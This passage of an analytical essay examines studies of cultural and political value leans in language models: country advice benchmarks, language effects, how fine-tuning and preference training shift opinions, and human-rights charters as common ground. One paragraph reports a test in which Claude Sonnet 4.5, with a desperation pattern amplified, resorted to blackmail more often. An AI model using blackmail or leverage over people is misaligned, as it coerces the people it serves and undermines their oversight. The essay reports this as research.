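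Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark for each country, taken from a World Values Survey question chosen to fit the dilemma. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was largest in the dilemma about the woman whose husband wants her to stop working (+1.85). It was slightly negative in the one about an employee who thinks a manager is wrong (-0.26), because the models tended to advise caution. Japan was the only country with a negative gap overall. The first two columns of the table below show the averages of the published scores and benchmarks across conditions and dilemmas.

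| User's country | Advice | Survey benchmark | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.68 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | -0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the gaps differ mainly because the benchmarks do. Japanese and Nigerian users got nearly the same advice. Japan's benchmark is the most individualist score possible (5) on four of the ten dilemmas, and Nigeria's is the least individualist (1) on two, so on those dilemmas the advice could differ from the benchmark in only one direction.

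The paper describes these values as the ends of the survey's answer scale. A national average can reach an end only if every respondent gives that answer, which is unlikely. The calculation probably rescaled the averages so that the highest and lowest countries fell at the ends. Japan's gap remained when Jeripity Venkata left out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but two of the dilemmas with a benchmark of 5 were still included. The sizes of the gaps and the reversal for Japan are therefore unreliable.

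The advice scores are more useful without the benchmarks. Among the nine countries other than the United States, Indian users got the most group-minded advice and German users the most individualist. So the models adapt to the user, though even the Indian average was not on the group-minded side of the scale's midpoint of 3. But the scoring models had access to each user's country, and their scores may partly reflect what is expected of people from that country. Their scores also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

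### "WEIRD in, WEIRD out"

Atari and colleagues sum up their explanation for the Western lean as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They call training data the most likely source, but they did not compare models with different training data. Their results would look the same if the lean came from the people who rate answers in post-training. Tao and colleagues list two more possible causes, the developers' values and English prompts.

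Nguyen and Ahmad think the lean reflects the way researchers have surveyed the models, with ten questions in English, more than it reflects the training data. They doubt the training data explains it because models made for other parts of the world did not move towards those regions on the map. The three Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained on a large amount of Chinese text, all landed in the self-expression half. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, had no position because of a missing answer. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in that answer with the middle of the scale as an illustration, the model came out near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country close by.

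This is weak evidence against the training-data explanation. AceGPT's developers added the Arabic text after pretraining, so the model doesn't test the effect of pretraining mainly on Arabic. It was also erratic, with the highest noise-to-signal ratio in the study (5.56, on abortion). The Qwen models are a better test, but a model can learn from large amounts of both Chinese and English text. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that they asked every question in English, and a model that had learned one set of norms from each language would probably have given the English set.

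In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. If that holds generally, part of the lean comes from asking in English rather than from the models themselves.

Results in languages other than English are less consistent. Atari told MacAndrew that his team had repeated its survey with newer models and in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed. Spanish is a weak test of whether language matters, since Spain is in Western Europe and Uruguay was already one of the countries whose answers were closest to GPT's. The advice audit stated the country in both its English and local-language versions. Switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly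 more group-minded and Gemini's slightly more individualist, while the difference for GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant.

The most direct evidence that pretraining text matters comes from Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. In *The Economist*'s test, it rated God as extremely important, answered that it was "very proud" to be a British citizen and favoured law and order more than any of the frontier models did. This suggests that very different text can produce very different answers, though one unusual model can't show how much of the lean in today's assistants comes from their training text.

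The article that Why Evolution Is True quotes also describes a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. The study compared languages within the same model, so differences between developers cannot explain this pattern. Post-training might still partly explain it. If developers do most post-training in English, a model's answers in other languages could stay closer to the text it learned from.

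## Training stages and the dispute over what to elicit

A survey of a finished model can't show which stage of training produced its answers. To find out, researchers can take a base model, vary its later training and test it as it changes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

Their test had 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At intervals during training, each model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classified answers and reported 92% agreement.

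### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

The researchers first fine-tuned the base models on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model generated. On the test topics, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

The models' answers moved towards those in whichever dataset they trained on. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts were a side effect. The WildChat answers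 came from a model that OpenAI had post-trained, so a model that imitates them may pick up some of OpenAI's choices.

The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models preference training on two common datasets, using three methods. They describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift", which understates some of their results. With one dataset and a method called SimPO, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.27 on climate change and 0.18 on immigration. The rise on immigration is larger than the shift from fine-tuning on Alpaca.

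Where preference training did little, this was probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and length and seldom in the position they take. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. The effect now depended on the method. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO, which directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, shifted support by 0.53, and SimPO shifted it by 0.15. PPO, the classic method for RLHF, left it unchanged, probably because it penalises a model for moving far from its starting point.

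These experiments compare two kinds of post-training. The researchers left the comparison between post-training and pretraining for later work. The speed of the change on WildChat suggests that the base model could already write neutral answers and that training only made them more likely, which would count as elicitation. But the change may also have been fast because a cautious, neutral style is easy to learn.

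### Opinions mixed in known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They took Pew questions on which most members of one group disagree with most members of another, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They reworded some of these questions in 25 ways each and built 11 training sets, varying one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They then trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or both.

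The researchers scored each model by the group whose majority answers it gave:

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model gives the Democratic answer on 90 questions and the Republican answer on 10. Its score is 0.9, so it has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on questions that had appeared in training in reworded form. This also happened when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of only their top answers, but the effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

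A second round of supervised fine-tuning could undo a lean of any strength if the new training set was nearly balanced. DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing group to undo a strong lean, and for some starting points the sequences with GRPO failed with every mixture. GRPO samples several answers from the model and rewards the better ones, so it gets little training signal when the model gives the same answer every time.

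Leans also passed from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, including one of school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers. Each smaller model picked up some of the lean of the model that had produced its training data, although that data contained no opinion questions. A developer who trains on another model's output may therefore copy its lean without noticing.

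The base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so Liu and colleagues did not score them. The study therefore does not measure the opinions that the models absorbed in pretraining. But models trained on one group's answers also moved towards that group, by a smaller amount, on questions outside the training set. They had probably learned in pretraining which opinions tend to go together, although some of the new questions may have resembled the training questions.

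### What pretraining contributes

Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, tested a base model directly. In 2021 they had an early version of GPT-3 summarise texts from several cultures, then judged together whether each summary kept the values of the original.

| Text | Summaries that kept its values |
|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 4 of 6 |
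| Simone de Beauvoir on men's ideal woman | 3 of 9 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | 6 of 20 |
| French government on secularism | 1 of 12 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 7 of 8 |

One summary of the firearms law warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to contact their representatives, which does sound American. The summaries of Merkel's speech are weaker evidence of an American outlook. One, in German, favoured limiting immigration, but many Germans were arguing for that online at the time. Also, one of the two prompts was "TL;DR", which web users often write before their own blunt version of a text, so a base model may continue it with a commenter's opinion.

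The team chose texts whose values differ from those of most Americans and had no comparison set of texts whose values match. OpenAI also changed the model during the tests without announcing it, and the team did not run a tuned model for comparison. The study shows that a model with little or no post-training can slant a text, so post-training cannot be the only source of slant. It can't show how often this happens or which culture is responsible.

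Training models further on chosen text gives better evidence of cause. Feng, Park and colleagues did this with partisan text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They found that pretrained models have political leanings that reinforce the polarisation in their training text, and that these leanings carry over into hate speech and misinformation detectors built on the models. Such an experiment can show that text changes a model's leaning, but not how much of an ordinary model's leaning comes from pretraining, because partisan text concentrated at the end of training may have more effect than the same text scattered through web data.

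The Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* cites two other results as signs that pretraining has a lasting influence. In one, base models predicted people's choices in multi-round strategic games better than their tuned versions, by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1, though the tuned models did better on single-round games. In the other, further fine-tuning weakened the effects of post-training more easily than those of pretraining. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that a second round of fine-tuning can reverse the first. A more direct test would be to pretrain two models on different text and then give both the same post-training, which none of these studies did.

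### Matching people who disagree

Even if researchers knew which stage supplied a model's values, a developer would still have to decide which values to bring out. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Their alignment score shows this conflict in an invented question with two options, where 80% of one group and 30% of another choose A. A model that puts 80% on A scores 1 with the first group and 0.5 with the second. A model that puts 55% on A scores 0.75 with both, and any other percentage would lower its score with at least one group.

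This limit applies to a model's default answers. As Santurkar and colleagues note, a model could score high on steerability for several groups that disagree, because it can give each group different answers. A skewed default therefore doesn't show that the model lacks other outlooks. For example, GPT-4o's default answers were far from those of Jordanians but came close when the prompt described someone from Jordan. If elicitation means bringing out the values of whichever person or group a model is serving, it doesn't require a single set of human values.

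Steering helps less when a decision affects people who disagree. A model that drafts a school's rules on religious dress can't give each family its own version. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that steering could worsen polarisation and create echo chambers. Johnson and colleagues conclude that no single moral framework can serve as the target for an AI system used worldwide. They want evaluations to show how models handle contested values rather than whether they conform to one ranking.

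### Who writes the target

In practice, developers choose which values to elicit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) uses five values to organise the company's public description of how its models should behave. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, companies that build on the models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

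This arrangement leaves many choices to users. A model faithful to its user's intent could help write a speech for either side of the abortion debate. But OpenAI still sets the boundaries, and someone has to interpret the words. Atari and colleagues object that groups differ even on what "harmful" or "diversity" means. The Spec also asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms, which raises the question of whose norms are relevant when, say, a Nigerian user asks about marriage.

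Writing down how a model should behave does not remove the influence of the training text, because the model learns what a word like "harm" means during training. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. In those situations, a model's behavior depends more on what it has already absorbed, unless post-training has taught it something more specific.

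### Human rights as common ground

A defender of elicitation can reply that the target need not include contested opinions. People who disagree about abortion can agree that an AI system should not help anyone start a pandemic. If alignment aims to avoid catastrophes, it may require only values that nearly everyone shares.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared four human rights charters. They argue that the charters share core principles such as dignity and equality, although the African charter gives more weight to collective rights and the Asian and Arab ones to state sovereignty and local values. They then tested whether models that give less WEIRD answers conflict more with these charters. Five models answered World Values Survey questions, and three of those models judged by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of a charter.

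The first column of figures below shows the rank correlation between a model's similarity to each country and whether that country is Western. The other columns show the percentage of the model's answers that the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
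| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This figure roughly matches their gap from GPT-4, in percentage points, under the Universal Declaration. By that standard, Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5, which has the strongest Western lean, and better than Llama-3. Under the Asian charter, BLOOM and Qwen both did better than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. The clearest pattern is that GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, but it was also one of the judges. The models also differ in size and post-training, so the results give little reason to think that making a model less WEIRD would make it more likely to violate human rights.

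The violation counts also combine answers that endorse violations with answers that only report them. Some of the flagged answers endorse discrimination, such as agreeing that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man". But the judges also flagged the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in the country's elections, which reports a violation of political rights.

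Two of the researchers classified 150 answers themselves and agreed on 88%. They disagreed, for example, about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. So people who accept the same charter and work on the same team can still disagree about how to apply it.

The UN convention in Johnson and colleagues' study raises the same difficulty. They suggest that GPT-3's summaries preserved its values so well because many countries had negotiated the wording. The passage says that men and women have the same right to decide on the number and spacing of their children. One of GPT-3's summaries was "The right to an abortion is a human right", and the researchers appear to count it among the seven of eight summaries they considered faithful. Many governments that ratified the convention would reject that reading.

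Hardly anyone disputes what the rule requires in the pandemic case, so disagreements of this kind do not affect it. The reply therefore works for a narrow set of cases. It does not cover most of what people ask assistants about, including the advice on marriage, work and family where models lean towards individualism. Accepting it also means giving up much of the original claim that models absorb human values in general.

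### Form without meaning

Bender and colleagues argue that language models learn only the form of language and have no access to its meaning. If so, there may be no values in them to elicit.

The Cosmos essay argues that use shapes meaning, so a model that learns how people use language also learns the norms of that use. It grants that these norms depend on the model's training text, but holds that they still constrain what the model writes when nobody is steering it away from them.

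As evidence, it cites Anthropic's research on patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. Anthropic thinks the model largely inherited these patterns from its training data. This suggests that what a model learns in pretraining can affect how the finished assistant behaves, although the research examined emotions rather than values.

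The essay also considers a harder problem. A model that predicts honest and dishonest people equally well knows the norms of honesty, but nothing yet makes it follow them, just as an actor who can play both a saint and a villain isn't necessarily a saint. The essay answers that post-training works because the model has this knowledge. This is a more modest claim than saying the norms constrain the model by themselves, and it is close to Wentworth's view that the hard part was getting later training to use the values.

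For elicitation, it may not matter much whether this knowledge counts as meaning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training models on some of a group's opinions moved them towards the group's other opinions, so post-training could draw on something the models had already learned. The doubt about meaning also weakens the critics' own case, because a model with no values has not absorbed those of dominant groups either. Critics can answer that they object to what models write, which can mislead or demean readers even if the model means nothing by it.
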